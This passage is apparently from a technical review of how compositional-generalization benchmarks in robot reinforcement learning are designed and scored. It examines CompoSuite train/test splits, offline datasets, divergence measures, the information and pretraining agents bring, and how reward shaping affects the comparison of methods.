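Mendez and colleagues tried to make every task require its own behavior. The wall and the doorway stand in the same place but block opposite parts of the space. The object always starts where the robot has to get around the obstacle to reach it. A pushing attempt ends if the robot lifts the object above a small height, so the agent can't carry the object instead of pushing it. The trash-can task requires the gripper to be outside the can at the end, whereas pick-and-place requires it to stay near the object. All components are discrete types with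 no intermediate values, which rules out the friction-and-gravity shortcut.

The agent observes where the object and the obstacle are, but not their shapes, so it needs a task descriptor to distinguish a plate from a box. It receives rewards for intermediate stages such as reaching and gripping the object.

The tasks also have to be solvable. Mendez and colleagues found that at least one of their trained agents had succeeded on 255 of the 256 tasks, although an occasional success doesn't show that an agent could solve a task reliably by recombining what it learned elsewhere.

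They proposed three kinds of split:

- In a uniform split, the training tasks are a random sample, and the test covers all the rest. Mendez and colleagues used samples of 56 and of 224 tasks.
- In a restricted split, only one of the 56 training tasks contains a chosen component, such as the IIWA arm. The test covers the other 63 tasks with that component. They compare this to the "jump" split of SCAN, in which the system has to combine a verb that it knows only on its own.
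- A smaller suite fixes one component, which leaves 64 tasks. The agent trains on 32 of them and faces the others in the test.

The restricted splits use components that agents had found easy to learn: the IIWA arm, the hollow box, the wall in front of the object and pick-and-place. If an agent fails on new IIWA tasks, the likely reason is therefore poor generalization rather than an awkward arm. The splits use the wall instead of "no obstacle", the easiest option on its axis, because an agent that can get around an obstacle can also manage without one.

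### One environment, different winners

Mendez and colleagues compared two kinds of agent on these splits. The multi-task agent used one neural network for all tasks. The modular agent had 16 small networks, or modules, one for each component. For each task it chained the four that applied, in the order obstacle, object, objective, arm, so that each module's output fed into the next. Both agents had about the same number of parameters in total and received the task descriptor, but the modular agent also got the state decomposition. These were their zero-shot success rates in 2022, averaged over three runs:

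| Split | Training tasks | Multi-task agent | Modular agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 56 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Uniform | 224 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| IIWA arm only | 32 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Pick-and-place only | 32 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Hollow box only | 32 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| No obstacle only | 32 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| One pick-and-place task | 56 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| One hollow-box task | 56 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| One task with the wall in front | 56 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
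| One IIWA task | 56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Which agent does better depends on the split. A researcher who reported only the uniform split with 224 tasks would conclude that modules more than double the success rate, while one who reported only the IIWA suite would conclude that they cut it by three quarters. Both differences are large compared with the variation between runs. The difference on the uniform split with 56 tasks is less certain, because the multi-task agent's success rate of 0.18 has a standard error of about 0.1.

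Mendez and colleagues suggest that the modular agent failed on the IIWA suite because its modules had too little to learn from. Each module trains only on tasks that contain its component, which is about 56 tasks when there are 224 in total. On the IIWA suite, each object, obstacle and objective module gets only about eight. This can't be the whole explanation, since most modules also get about eight tasks on the pick-and-place suite, where the modular agent scored 0.40. The pattern is clearer for the multi-task agent, which did well when the arm stayed the same and poorly on the three small suites where the arm varied. This suggests that new combinations involving different arms were its main difficulty.

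Agents got 10 million steps on each training task, so increasing the number of tasks from 56 to 224 also increased total practice from 560 million steps to 2.24 billion. The modular agent's success on its training tasks roughly doubled, from a little above 0.40. Part of its rise from 0.08 to 0.88 on new tasks therefore reflects better learning of the parts. The rest reflects better recombination, because the agent trained on 56 tasks did much worse on new tasks than on its training tasks, while the one trained on 224 did almost as well on both. A split that changed the number of tasks but kept total practice constant would separate the effect of more tasks from that of more practice.

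Agents could also have passed without recombining anything. An agent asked to put a plate on a shelf might succeed by repeating what it had learned to do with another object. To check for this, Mendez and colleagues took each test task on which an agent had some success, looked at the training tasks that differed from it in a single component, and found the one whose policy worked best on the test task. If agents were merely reusing old policies, the success of that policy should predict the agent's own success. But it explained only a small share of the variance ($R^2$), 0.19 for the multi-task agent and 0.03 for the modular one.

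This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but $R^2$ measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not how high they are. If the borrowed policies and the agent had both succeeded in about 90% of attempts on every task, $R^2$ could still have been close to zero, even though copying would have been enough to pass. The average success rate of the borrowed policies would show more directly whether copying was enough.

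### How new is a new combination?

Both uniform splits test only on four-component combinations that the agent has not seen in training, but these combinations are new to very different degrees. Suppose the test task is to get a Panda arm around the wall in front of a plate and put the plate on a shelf. Panda, plate and wall occur together in four tasks, one for each objective. The test task is one of the four, so the combination of Panda, plate and wall is new only if the other three tasks are also missing from training.

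With 56 training tasks, 199 of the 255 other tasks are held out, so the chance of this is

$$\frac{199}{255}\cdot\frac{198}{254}\cdot\frac{197}{253} \approx 0.47$$

With 224 training tasks, only 31 of the others are held out, and the chance is

$$\frac{31}{255}\cdot\frac{30}{254}\cdot\frac{29}{253} \approx 0.0016$$

The same reasoning gives other measures of novelty for a randomly chosen test task:

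| | 56 training tasks | 224 training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given triple is new | 0.47 | 0.0016 |
| Chance that at least one of its four triples is new | 0.93 | 0.007 |
| Chance that a given pair is new | 0.02 | practically zero |
| Training tasks that differ from it in one component, out of 12 | 2.6 on average | 10.5 on average |

With 224 training tasks, the agent has almost certainly seen every triple of components, such as the Panda getting around the wall to a plate or the Panda putting a plate on a shelf. For a new task, it only has to combine triples that overlap almost completely. With 56 training tasks, it will typically have seen only about half of the triples, and for the rest it has to infer how three components interact from what it knows about pairs. The modular agent's 0.88 with 224 tasks therefore shows that it could generalize when few combinations were missing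 from training. Its 0.08 with 56 tasks comes from a test closer to the usual reason for wanting compositional generalization, which is to solve many tasks after training on few.

The restricted splits are harder still. In 48 of the 63 test tasks, an agent that has trained on a single IIWA task has never seen the IIWA arm with the task's object. The count is the same for obstacles and for objectives. A given pair that includes the arm is therefore new with probability 0.76, compared with 0.02 in the uniform split of the same size. We would expect the near-zero scores on these splits if agents need to see a component in several settings before they can separate it from its surroundings.

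A larger training set doesn't guarantee an easier test. *A Large Recurrent Action Model* (2024) uses 240 CompoSuite tasks for training and holds out 16. These 16 are all the tasks that combine the Panda arm with the wall in front of the object, so the agent never sees that pair in training. Two of the four triples in every test task are also new. This split has more training tasks than the uniform one, which has 224, but it is harder in terms of the pairs and triples it withholds. A success rate on "unseen CompoSuite tasks" therefore means little unless the paper also lists the tasks.

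### Recorded data and published lists

Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, published such lists. They also recorded data for offline RL, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of past experience and can't try anything out during training. Each of their four datasets contains a million steps for every CompoSuite task. The datasets differ in the skill of the agents that produced them:

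- The expert data come from an agent trained up to 90% success on every task.
- The medium data come from an agent trained up to 30% success.
- The medium-replay data are a sample of what an agent experienced on its way to 30% success.
- The warmstart data come from the early training of separate agents, which succeeded in about 1% of attempts.

The lists cover three settings. The uniform setting has 224 training tasks and 32 test tasks, and the restricted setting has 56 and 63. The compositional sampling setting also has 224 training tasks, but only 76 come with expert data. The other 148 come with poorer data, for instance from the warmstart set. All 16 components occur equally often in the expert data, so in principle an agent can learn every component from good examples and use that knowledge to interpret the poorer ones.

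Hussing and colleagues trained two kinds of learner, each with a plain and a modular network. Behavioral cloning is a form of imitation learning that copies whatever the recorded agent did. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) also uses the recorded rewards, so it can favor the better attempts. The table gives success on test tasks, with success on training tasks in parentheses:

| Training data | Plain cloning | Modular cloning | Plain IQL | Modular IQL |
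|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, uniform | 0.73 (0.87) | 0.88 (0.97) | 0.68 (0.65) | 0.86 (0.90) |
| Medium, uniform | 0.21 (0.24) | 0.22 (0.28) | 0.24 (0.30) | 0.38 (0.47) |
| Expert and warmstart, compositional sampling | 0.07 (0.29) | 0.17 (0.35) | 0.07 (0.18) | 0.18 (0.30) |
| Expert, one IIWA task | 0.02 (0.95) | 0.11 (0.98) | 0.03 (0.70) | 0.18 (0.95) |
| Expert, one pick-and-place task | 0.06 (0.88) | 0.13 (0.97) | 0.07 (0.64) | 0.16 (0.93) |
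| Expert, one hollow-box task | 0.08 (0.92) | 0.25 (0.97) | 0.11 (0.69) | 0.14 (0.97) |
| Expert, one task with the wall in front | 0.02 (0.88) | 0.10 (0.99) | 0.02 (0.64) | 0.04 (0.96) |

The restricted splits give the clearest evidence of a failure to generalize, because modular cloning succeeded in at least 97% of attempts at its training tasks but no more than 25% of attempts at new ones. In the 2022 experiments, an agent that failed on new tasks might not have learned its training tasks well either. The comparison with the uniform split is harder to interpret, since the restricted agents also had only a quarter as many training tasks.

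The modular network also did better than the plain one on all four restricted splits, whereas in 2022 it had done worse on three of them and no better on the fourth. Perhaps a modular network can learn to handle a rarely seen component from good examples but not by trial and error. Whatever the reason, researchers need to know both the split and how the agents trained to infer how two architectures will rank.

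Compositional sampling shows that average data quality isn't enough either. Its training data contain about as many successes as the medium data, because 76 of the 224 tasks have expert data with a 90% success rate, which gives roughly 31% overall. Plain cloning did slightly better on the training tasks with this mixture than with the medium data, 0.29 compared with 0.24, but only a third as well on the test tasks. Even modular cloning scored only 0.35 on the training tasks, about what an agent would score by solving all 76 expert tasks and none of the other 148. The agents apparently transferred little from the tasks with good examples to the tasks with bad ones.

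The good results on the uniform split may partly reflect the source of the expert data, a single modular agent that practised all 256 tasks, including the later test tasks. Its behavior on the training tasks may therefore be built from parts that also fit the test tasks, and a learner that copies it could pick up those parts. Demonstrations from people, or from a separate agent for each task, might be harder to recombine. Hussing and colleagues could check this by recording experts that had never practised the test tasks.

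### Work since the datasets

Pham, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, train a generative model on the expert data from known tasks and use it to produce artificial experience for new ones. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until what remains is a plausible record of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A separate encoder for each component translates that component's part of the state into a common internal format. The model learns from data how the components affect one another, whereas the modular agent of 2022 put them in a fixed order.

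For each new task, Pham and colleagues generate about a million steps of artificial experience, train a policy on them, and test the policy in the simulator. If it succeeds in enough attempts (initially more than 80%), they add the artificial data to the generative model's training set and start another round.

They trained on 14 of the 64 IIWA tasks and tested on 32 of the other 50. After four rounds, the policies succeeded in 55% of attempts, 22 percentage points more than after the first generation of data. For comparison, they trained an existing method, RLPD, directly on each test task for 100,000 steps with access to the same expert data, but it almost never succeeded.

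We can't compare this 55% with the 2022 results on the IIWA suite, where the multi-task agent reached 49% and the modular one 12%. Those agents trained on 32 tasks, not 14, and had no expert data. The new method is also not strictly zero-shot, because Pham and colleagues use attempts at the test tasks to decide which data to add and which policy to keep.

Keeping the best result can also inflate a score. If a policy succeeds half the time, and researchers run ten tests of ten attempts each and report the best, they will report 74% on average. Pham and colleagues keep the best policy from a series of tests with ten attempts each. But they also report each round's average without carrying over earlier bests, except on tasks that had already passed the threshold, and that average rises too. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

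Another of their experiments varies the split properly, changing the number of training tasks while keeping the same 32 test tasks. Using the published lists, they trained an ordinary, non-compositional generative model on 56, 98, 140, 182 or 224 tasks. They then compared policies trained on its artificial data with policies trained on real data from the test tasks. With more than 182 training tasks, the artificial data reduced the return by less than 15%. The model still generalized well with 98 tasks, but with 56 the gap grew steeply. If the lists are random samples, the chance that a given triple in a test task is new is 0.0016 with 224 training tasks, 0.02 with 182, 0.09 with 140, 0.23 with 98 and 0.47 with 56. The model thus generalized well as long as most triples had appeared in training.

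Pham and colleagues trained on 14 of 64 tasks in their main experiment because that is about the same proportion as 56 of 256. The chance that the arm and two given components form a triple not seen in training is also almost the same, at 0.46 and 0.47 respectively. Yet their model's lead over the non-compositional one shrank slightly when they repeated the experiment with 56 of 256. One difference is that an object occurs in 14 training tasks on average in the larger setting, but in only three or four in the smaller one. A useful description of a split therefore includes both how new the test combinations are and how often each component occurs in training.

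### Measuring a split

Language researchers already measure both, with the atom and compound divergences that Keysers and colleagues used to build CFQ. A good split has a low divergence for the parts and a high one for their combinations. On CFQ, compound divergence predicted accuracy well, with an $R^2$ between 0.81 and 0.88 depending on the network. The length ratio between training and test examples, another plausible reason for failure, had an $R^2$ of only 0.11 to 0.22. A follow-up on larger datasets, *-CFQ* (2020), found that the relationship also holds for networks designed for compositional generalization. The measure requires a record of which rules produced each example, which CFQ has because a program generated its questions. CompoSuite has an equivalent record, since every task is a list of four components.

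We can therefore calculate the divergences of CompoSuite's splits once we decide what counts as a compound. If we use whole tasks, the divergence is always 1, because no test task occurs in training. If we use triples, the uniform split has an average compound divergence of about 0.45 with 56 training tasks and 0.12 with 224. Its atom divergence is about 0.01 in both cases, within the limit of 0.02 that Keysers and colleagues set. The two splits therefore differ mainly in how novel their combinations are, as they should.

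The other splits don't meet the limit. When all 16 test tasks combine the Panda arm with the wall in front of the object, the atom divergence is about 0.28. An agent that is bad at controlling the Panda would do badly on such a test, even if it recombined its skills perfectly. In the restricted split with one IIWA task, the atom divergence is about 0.22. That is partly deliberate, since the split is meant to test a component that the agent has rarely seen. But the low scores then reflect both the rarity of the component and the newness of its combinations.

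Designers can withhold whole pairs and still keep the components balanced if they withhold several pairs at once:

| | No obstacle | Wall in front | Doorway | Wall between bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IIWA** | training | test | training | training |
| **Jaco** | training | training | test | training |
| **Gen3** | training | training | training | test |
| **Panda** | test | training | training | training |

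Each cell stands for 16 tasks, so this gives 192 training tasks and 64 test tasks. Each arm and each obstacle appears in the same share of tasks in both sets, so the atom divergence is zero, but every test task combines an arm and an obstacle that the agent never saw together in training. Designers could repeat this with any two of the four axes and compare the results to see which pairs of components are hard to recombine.

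By this measure, all four withheld pairs in the table are equally new, but the Panda with no obstacle is an easy test, as Mendez and colleagues noted when they left "no obstacle" out of their restricted splits. A similar problem arose with CFQ when *Improving Compositional Generalization in Classification Tasks via Structure Annotations* (2021) turned the dataset into a task of judging whether a question and a database query match. The wrong queries had to be plausible mistakes by trained models, because otherwise the task became too easy and probably wouldn't have required compositional generalization, however carefully the designers had split the data.

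Divergence is harder to apply to RL than to a file of questions. It is calculated from the tasks on the training list, but an agent that learns by trial and error partly determines its own experience. If it never manages to grip the plate, it has no experience of carrying a plate over a wall, even if a quarter of its training tasks involve plates. Such an agent is less familiar with the parts than their frequency on the list would suggest. Designers could correct for this by counting a component or a pair as familiar only if the agent has succeeded at some training task that contains it.

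## What the agent is told and what it already knows

Two agents can train on the same tasks and be tested on the same held-out combinations, but their results aren't comparable if one has more information. That agent may be told which components make up the new task, or it may have trained on something similar before the experiment. If researchers don't report such differences, readers will credit their effects to the algorithm.

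### Naming the parts

A task descriptor specifies which components make up the agent's current task. In CompoSuite it is a list of 16 numbers, one for each component. If a Panda arm has to get around the wall in front of a plate and put the plate on a shelf, the numbers for the arm, wall, plate and shelf are 1 and the other twelve are 0. Without the descriptor, the agent can't observe whether the object is a plate or a box.

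Mendez and colleagues therefore proposed two settings. In the zero-shot setting, the agent receives the descriptor and has to solve the new task without practising it. In the few-shot setting, it receives no descriptor and has to discover the components from a small amount of experience. It might try to grip the object from above, fail, and infer that the object isn't a box.

A few-shot score therefore depends on how quickly the agent explores as well as on how well it recombines. An agent that could lift a plate over a wall perfectly would still do badly if it took too long to find out that it was holding a plate. The few-shot agent also has less information but more practice, so comparing the two settings does not show how much the descriptor helps. To measure that, researchers would have to give two agents the same amount of practice and only one of them the descriptor.

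A state decomposition specifies which numbers in the agent's observation describe the arm, the object, the obstacle and the goal. CompoSuite's modular agent needs this information because each of its modules receives only the numbers for its own component. The multi-task agent gets the same numbers in one long list and has to learn which ones belong together. Mendez and colleagues point out that either setting can be run with or without the decomposition, and ask researchers to state which they used.

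The modular agent only has to learn what each module should compute. The descriptor selects the right modules, the decomposition sends each module the right inputs, and the designers chose the order of the modules from 24 possibilities. If the agent succeeds on new tasks, that shows it can use a structure people gave it, but not that it could have found one. On one split, it scored 0.88 and the multi-task agent scored 0.41. This may be because its modules are separate, or because it was told which module goes with which component. Testing a modular network that had to learn which modules to use would help separate the two explanations.

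Designers often know the structure already, which is a reason to give it to the agent. An engineer who replaces one robot arm with another knows which arm is attached and which sensors belong to it, and gains nothing by making a network rediscover this. CompoSuite's four axes follow the modules from which engineers commonly build robot programs: finding a grip, avoiding obstacles, planning the task and moving the joints. The case for giving the agent the structure is weaker for objects, since nobody gives a table-clearing robot a list of what is on the table, and it doesn't apply in fields where nobody knows what the right parts are. Using a known structure and finding an unknown one are both worth testing, but a good score on one is little evidence of ability at the other.

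### Subtasks, instructions and software

For tasks with a sequence of steps, designers can also give the agent a list of subtasks and a signal when it finishes each one. The racing-car method of Jothimurugan and colleagues uses both. The designer has to list the kinds of track segment, and the agent has to know when one segment ends and which comes next.

The completion signal can greatly increase an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent carries out every subtask perfectly but has to judge from camera images when to move on, and each judgment has a 95% chance of being correct. It would complete five subtasks in about 77% of attempts, because $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$. With a perfect signal from the simulator, the same agent would succeed every time. Outside a simulator, someone has to build a detector for each subtask, or the agent has to learn to recognize success, as Li and colleagues' agent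 did from recordings in DrawerWorld.

An instruction in ordinary language can replace the descriptor, but then the agent has to work out which words refer to which parts of the scene. *Zero-Shot Compositional Policy Learning via Language Grounding*, by Cao, Wang and colleagues, tests this with BabyAI++, which adds colored floor tiles with special effects to the BabyAI gridworld. A tile may end the attempt, take three actions to leave, or swap the agent's left and right turns. The pairing of colors and effects changes between attempts, and the agent can read the current pairing in a short text.

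On one training level, blue tiles are either traps or swap left and right, while green tiles are either slippery or swap left and right. A slippery blue tile is then a new combination of a familiar color and a familiar effect. Agents that combined text and image in either of two standard ways did much worse when new combinations appeared, although the text contained everything they needed. The drop probably understates the problem, because the test also includes the old combinations. A third agent, which uses attention to match each sentence of the text to the squares it describes, did better.

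All three networks received the same text, so a list of inputs would show no difference between them. But the third had a built-in assumption about how descriptions relate to places. When researchers report what an agent was given, they should include such assumptions.

With language models, much of the supplied structure lies in the harness, the software that decides what text the model receives and what tools it can use. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained the same model with different harnesses on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. One harness keeps the long text out of the model's input, and the model writes code that sends short pieces of it to other language model calls. With this harness, scores on the long tasks closely followed scores on the short ones. Without a harness, the model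 often did better on the short training tasks, but the improvement didn't carry over to the long ones.

This harness supplies less than CompoSuite's modules do, because the model still has to learn how to divide the work. Even so, a results table with only the model's name would omit the main reason for the difference. The experiment mostly tests productivity, the ability to handle longer tasks, so it doesn't show that a harness helps as much with new pairings.

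Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab attribute the result to each call receiving an "in-distribution" input, meaning one the model can reasonably handle. They check whether the model solves such inputs reliably, but not whether the inputs occurred in its training data, which would be very hard to check for most pretrained models.

### What a model met before the experiment

If an agent starts from random weights, its designers can list every task it has trained on. With a pretrained model, the pretraining data may already include the combination that the designers withheld, or a very similar one. For this reason, T5's high score on SCAN's "jump" split was doubtful evidence of compositional generalization.

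To test how much such exposure matters, Sun and colleagues extended an experiment by Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, replacing words in the language datasets with words absent from the pretraining data. The scores of pretrained models dropped sharply, while those of models without pretraining did not. This suggests that the original scores partly reflected familiarity with the words. But a pretrained model may also handle strange strings of letters badly for other reasons, so the drop doesn't prove that the models were worse at composition than they had seemed.

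Pretraining has benefits besides exposing a model to the tested content. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, pretrained some models only on languages other than English and others only on program code. On SCAN and on COGS, another dataset in English, both kinds did significantly better than models trained from scratch. Code contains many English words, but the result for other languages is harder to explain by exposure. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made the scores worse. Pretraining therefore seems to teach something general about structured sequences, if they resemble language closely enough. Neither experiment measures how much of a particular model's score comes from each source.

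Robotics has the same problem. Wilcox and colleagues note that it is hard to construct tasks that are certain not to be in DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings, because nobody knows exactly what it covers.

A partial check is to compare scores on a random split with scores on a split that withholds combinations. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) finds that pretrained models do much worse on the withheld combinations, even though they may have seen some of them before. The check is more informative when a model fails, since earlier exposure would normally have made the task easier. A model that succeeds may have recombined familiar parts or remembered the whole combination.

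### A language model with two robot arms

Wilcox and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose language model, on the two-armed half of their suite without training it on the suite's demonstrations. They adapted a harness that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed for *An Unexpected Robot Policy*. At each turn the model receives the instruction, three camera images, the positions of both arms and the number of steps left. It gets no object positions or depth measurements. It replies with a target for one or both hands, and conventional software moves the joints.

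GPT-6.1-Sol succeeded in 41.2% of attempts at the suite's familiar tasks, 34.7% at new compositions and 52.4% at tasks with new categories of object. π0.5, the best of the models trained on the demonstrations, succeeded in 68.7%, 37.5% and 18.6% respectively. These figures can't show that GPT-6.1-Sol loses only a little when it has to recombine familiar skills.

The "familiar" tasks are familiar only to models that trained on the demonstrations. GPT-6.1-Sol did not, so all three sets are new to it in the same sense, though its pretraining may have covered parts of any of them. The difference between its scores on familiar tasks and new compositions could also be chance. It had 10 attempts per task, compared with 50 for the other models, so its score on new compositions is based on only 150 attempts. The 95% intervals overlap, at 37.3% to 45.3% for familiar tasks and 27.5% to 42.6% for new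 compositions.

The sets also contain different mixtures of tasks. Sorting the published results by kind of task gives these success rates, with the number of attempts in parentheses:

| Kind of task | Familiar tasks | New compositions | New object categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object | 64.1% (270) | 74.0% (50) | 57.0% (100) |
| Pass an object from one hand to the other | 26.5% (170) | none | 73.3% (30) |
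| Use a cabinet or a box | 13.1% (130) | 12.9% (70) | 25.0% (40) |
| Move two objects | none | 20.0% (30) | none |
| All tasks | 41.2% (570) | 34.7% (150) | 52.4% (170) |

The model did no worse on new compositions when it had to move one object or use a cabinet or box. Its overall score on new compositions was lower because nearly half of them involve cabinets and boxes, which it handles badly, and another fifth involve two objects. Similarly, much of its advantage on new object categories comes from 30 attempts at passing objects between hands.

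Only the results on two-object tasks suggest that the model has difficulty with composition. If it placed each object with a probability of 64.1%, independently of the other, it would place both in about 41% of attempts. It placed both in 6 of 30 attempts (20%). However, it had the same 500-step limit for two objects as for one, so it may have run out of time.

Without any training on the suite, the model performed nearly as well as π0.5 on new compositions and far better on new object categories, probably because it had already learned what radishes and scones look like. These results are useful for choosing a robot controller, but they aren't evidence that the model recombined parts it had learned separately.

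The models trained on the demonstrations don't provide a clean comparison either, since most of them, including π0.5, also build on pretrained models. Wilcox and colleagues trained one policy from scratch, the only model whose training history is fully known. It succeeded in only 13.0% of attempts at the familiar tasks and 5.7% of attempts at new compositions. Because it had barely learned the parts, its failures on new compositions are weak evidence about its ability to combine them.

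### Replacing the familiar content

Researchers can make prior exposure matter less by removing content that a model might recognize. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied what RL adds to a small language model that already knew some mathematics. They gave it arithmetic problems in which arbitrary symbols replace the numbers from 0 to 10. The arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after division by 11 counts, and 10 + 10 gives 9.

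In one problem, e10 stands for 7, e2 for 3, e8 for 10 and e5 for 4. The model has to take e10, add e2, add e8 and multiply by e5. In ordinary numbers,

$$7 + 3 = 10, \qquad 10 + 10 \equiv 9, \qquad 9 \times 4 \equiv 3 \pmod{11}$$

so the answer is e2. Each problem comes with a new random assignment of symbols. A model that had memorized "e10 plus e2 is e8" would therefore usually get the next problem wrong. The researchers could then teach the model particular methods with worked examples of two to five steps, and study what RL did with those methods on longer problems.

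Relabelling leaves some prior knowledge in place. The worked examples begin by translating the symbols back into numbers, and the model can then use the arithmetic it learned in pretraining. That is acceptable in a test of composition if single additions and multiplications are meant to be the familiar parts. But the translation can also go wrong, so a model may fail a long problem even though it can combine the operations. Testing it on one-step problems with the same kind of symbols would show how often this happens.

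BabyAI++ already uses a similar idea in a gridworld. A pretrained model may have learned what "slippery" means, but it can't have learned in advance that the blue tiles are slippery this time. The objects in robot manipulation tasks are harder to disguise. If a designer calls a plate a "dax", the model can still recognize the plate and may have learned how people hold one. Objects with invented shapes would give the model less to recognize.

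Designers can also relabel the actions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues reversed the signs of the coordinates that GPT-6 Astra, another general-purpose language model, uses to direct a robot's hands. The model had picked up the right object in all eight scenes with the usual coordinates, but did so in only four after the change. One attempt per scene is too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that the model's normal performance depends partly on familiar conventions.

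### One ranking or separate tracks

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also produced a good example of an open ranking by running GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a suite of 42 simulated tasks, and comparing it with 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard. Astra came first with an average success rate of 22.5%, compared with 19.3% for the best of the others. But only Astra had received a description of each task and of the stages that earn partial credit. The researchers did withhold ready-made commands for picking and placing, because these would have solved part of the task. They describe contamination from pretraining as "unquantified rather than ruled out".

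The extra text can't explain Astra's whole performance, because GPT-5.5 had it too and succeeded in less than 1% of attempts. It could still account for a lead of three percentage points. Running Astra without the text would show whether it does.

Extra information can lower an agent's success rate, so readers cannot correct for it by assuming that it always helps. When the researchers showed Astra images and hand positions from one successful attempt at the same task in a different layout, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9%. A description in words of such an attempt reduced it to 12.9%.

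The argument for an open ranking is that users care whether a robot can clear the table, not where it learned to. Excluding language models would also have hidden the finding that one of them could beat specialized robot policies without any robot-specific training. Separate tracks can also multiply quickly, since dividing agents by whether they have a descriptor, a state decomposition and pretraining already makes eight. With only a few entries in each, there would again be nothing to compare most results with.

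But an open ranking doesn't show why one agent did better, and it may not be stable. Sun and colleagues considered uncontrolled exposure in pretraining as one possible reason why models rank differently on different language datasets.

Pretraining most clearly justifies a separate track, because researchers can verify that a combination is new to an agent only if they know the agent's training history. A separate track would be little burden in RL, where agents often start from random weights. Descriptors and decompositions don't need their own tracks if researchers run the same agent with and without them and publish both scores. Some modular agents can't run without a decomposition, and researchers should note this in those agents' entries.

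Zhang, Wang and colleagues show what a full declaration could look like. In a separate experiment, Astra wrote a program to play a simulated piano with two robot hands. The researchers listed what it could read, including the score, the key positions and the hands' joint angles, and what they withheld, including human fingerings and the actions of an earlier RL agent. Afterwards they checked all 201 of Astra's shell commands for violations.

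Such lists can also prevent misreadings of an agent's behavior. In one RoboDojo task, a tube in one of the robot's hands blocked that hand's camera, and Astra moved the other hand so that its camera could see the rack. The researchers had recommended in the prompt that Astra use an idle camera, but a reader who didn't know this could think Astra had found the solution on its own.

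## Rewards, baselines and the number of runs

Rewards also give an agent information about its progress during training, so an agent that gets them more often can beat one that is just as good at recombining its skills.

### Dense and sparse reward

A sparse reward comes only when an agent completes a task or subtask, while a dense reward comes with each step of progress. Suppose an agent has to grip a plate, lift it and put it on a shelf, and random movements achieve each stage about once in a hundred tries. An agent rewarded only for putting the plate on the shelf will get its first reward after about a million attempts. An agent rewarded for every stage will get one after about a hundred, and it can practise gripping before it has to lift.

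Compositional methods often come with such intermediate rewards, because a designer who divides a task into subtasks usually also specifies when each one is complete. If the baseline gets only the final reward, the comparison changes two things at once. Researchers can separate them by training both agents with both rewards. Suppose that gave these success rates:

| | Final reward only | Reward for each stage |
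|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary agent** | 5% | 70% |
| **Compositional agent** | 10% | 80% |

A paper that compared only the ordinary agent given final reward and the compositional agent given staged reward would report a 75-point lead for the compositional agent, although composition accounts for 5 or 10 of those points.

CompoSuite avoids the problem by giving every agent the same staged reward. In the shelf tasks, the agent earns more as its gripper gets closer to the object, then for gripping it, lifting it, turning the gripper to face the shelf and approaching the shelf. It receives the maximum reward of 1 only when it completes the task. CompoSuite also supports sparse reward, but its designers warn that this makes exploration extremely hard, and if an agent never grips the object, we can't tell whether it would have recombined its skills. Hussing and colleagues point out that the reward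 function depends only on the objective, not on the arm, object or obstacle. Four reward functions therefore cover all 256 tasks, and nobody has to tune one for a particular held-out combination.

Staged reward also reveals the order of the stages. This is harmless in CompoSuite, which tests functional composition, but it would reveal part of the answer in a test of whether an agent can find the right order of subtasks by itself.

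Dense reward is also a poor final score. A CompoSuite attempt lasts up to 500 steps and gives reward at every step, so an agent can accumulate return by staying close to an object it never delivers. In Hussing and colleagues' experiments, plain cloning on the medium-replay data had an average return of 95 on new tasks but a success rate of zero. On the medium data, plain cloning had a higher return on its training tasks than plain IQL (191 versus 177), but IQL solved more of them. A benchmark can let agents train with dense reward and still rank them by success.

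### Four robot tasks with a shared reward

Bakirtzis and colleagues tried to avoid an unfair reward when they tested their gluing theory in 2024. They used four tasks from robosuite, the simulator on which CompoSuite also runs: lifting a block, stacking one block on another, fitting a nut around a pole, and putting a soda can in a bin. They divided the tasks into subtasks and trained a separate agent for each one:

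| Subtask | What the agent observes | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Positions of the hand and the object | Movement of the hand in any direction |
| Lift | Heights of the hand and the object, width of the gripper | Movement up and down, and the gripper |
| Transport | Position of the hand | Movement of the hand, with the gripper closed |
| Place | Positions of the hand, the object and the goal, width of the gripper | Movement of the hand in any direction, and the gripper |

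Each subtask has its own dense reward. When reaching, the agent earns the amount by which a step reduces the distance $d$ between hand and object. Over a whole attempt these rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (d_t - d_{t+1}) = d_0 - d_T$$

so the agent can't collect extra reward by moving back and forth. Completing a subtask pays another 10, and the next agent takes over.

The baseline was a single agent that learned the whole task and received the sum of the subtask rewards. Both methods used soft actor-critic, a standard RL algorithm that learns from stored experience and encourages the agent to vary its actions. Bakirtzis and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and tested it every 2,000 steps on 20 attempts with randomly placed objects.

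The compositional method reached 100% success at lifting a block after about 150,000 steps, while the baseline leveled off after about 225,000. At stacking, the compositional method exceeded 90% and the baseline had difficulty reaching 50%. The compositional method also learned better policies in fewer steps on the other two tasks.

This comparison is fairer than one with a sparse-reward baseline, but the subtask agents had other advantages. An agent carrying an object couldn't open the gripper, whereas the baseline had to learn not to let go. While lifting, an agent's observation had three numbers and its action had two. The results show that the combination of filtered observations, restricted actions and separate policies helps. To measure what the separate policies contribute, researchers could train one network on the whole task, with the active subtask as an input and the same filters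 and restrictions.

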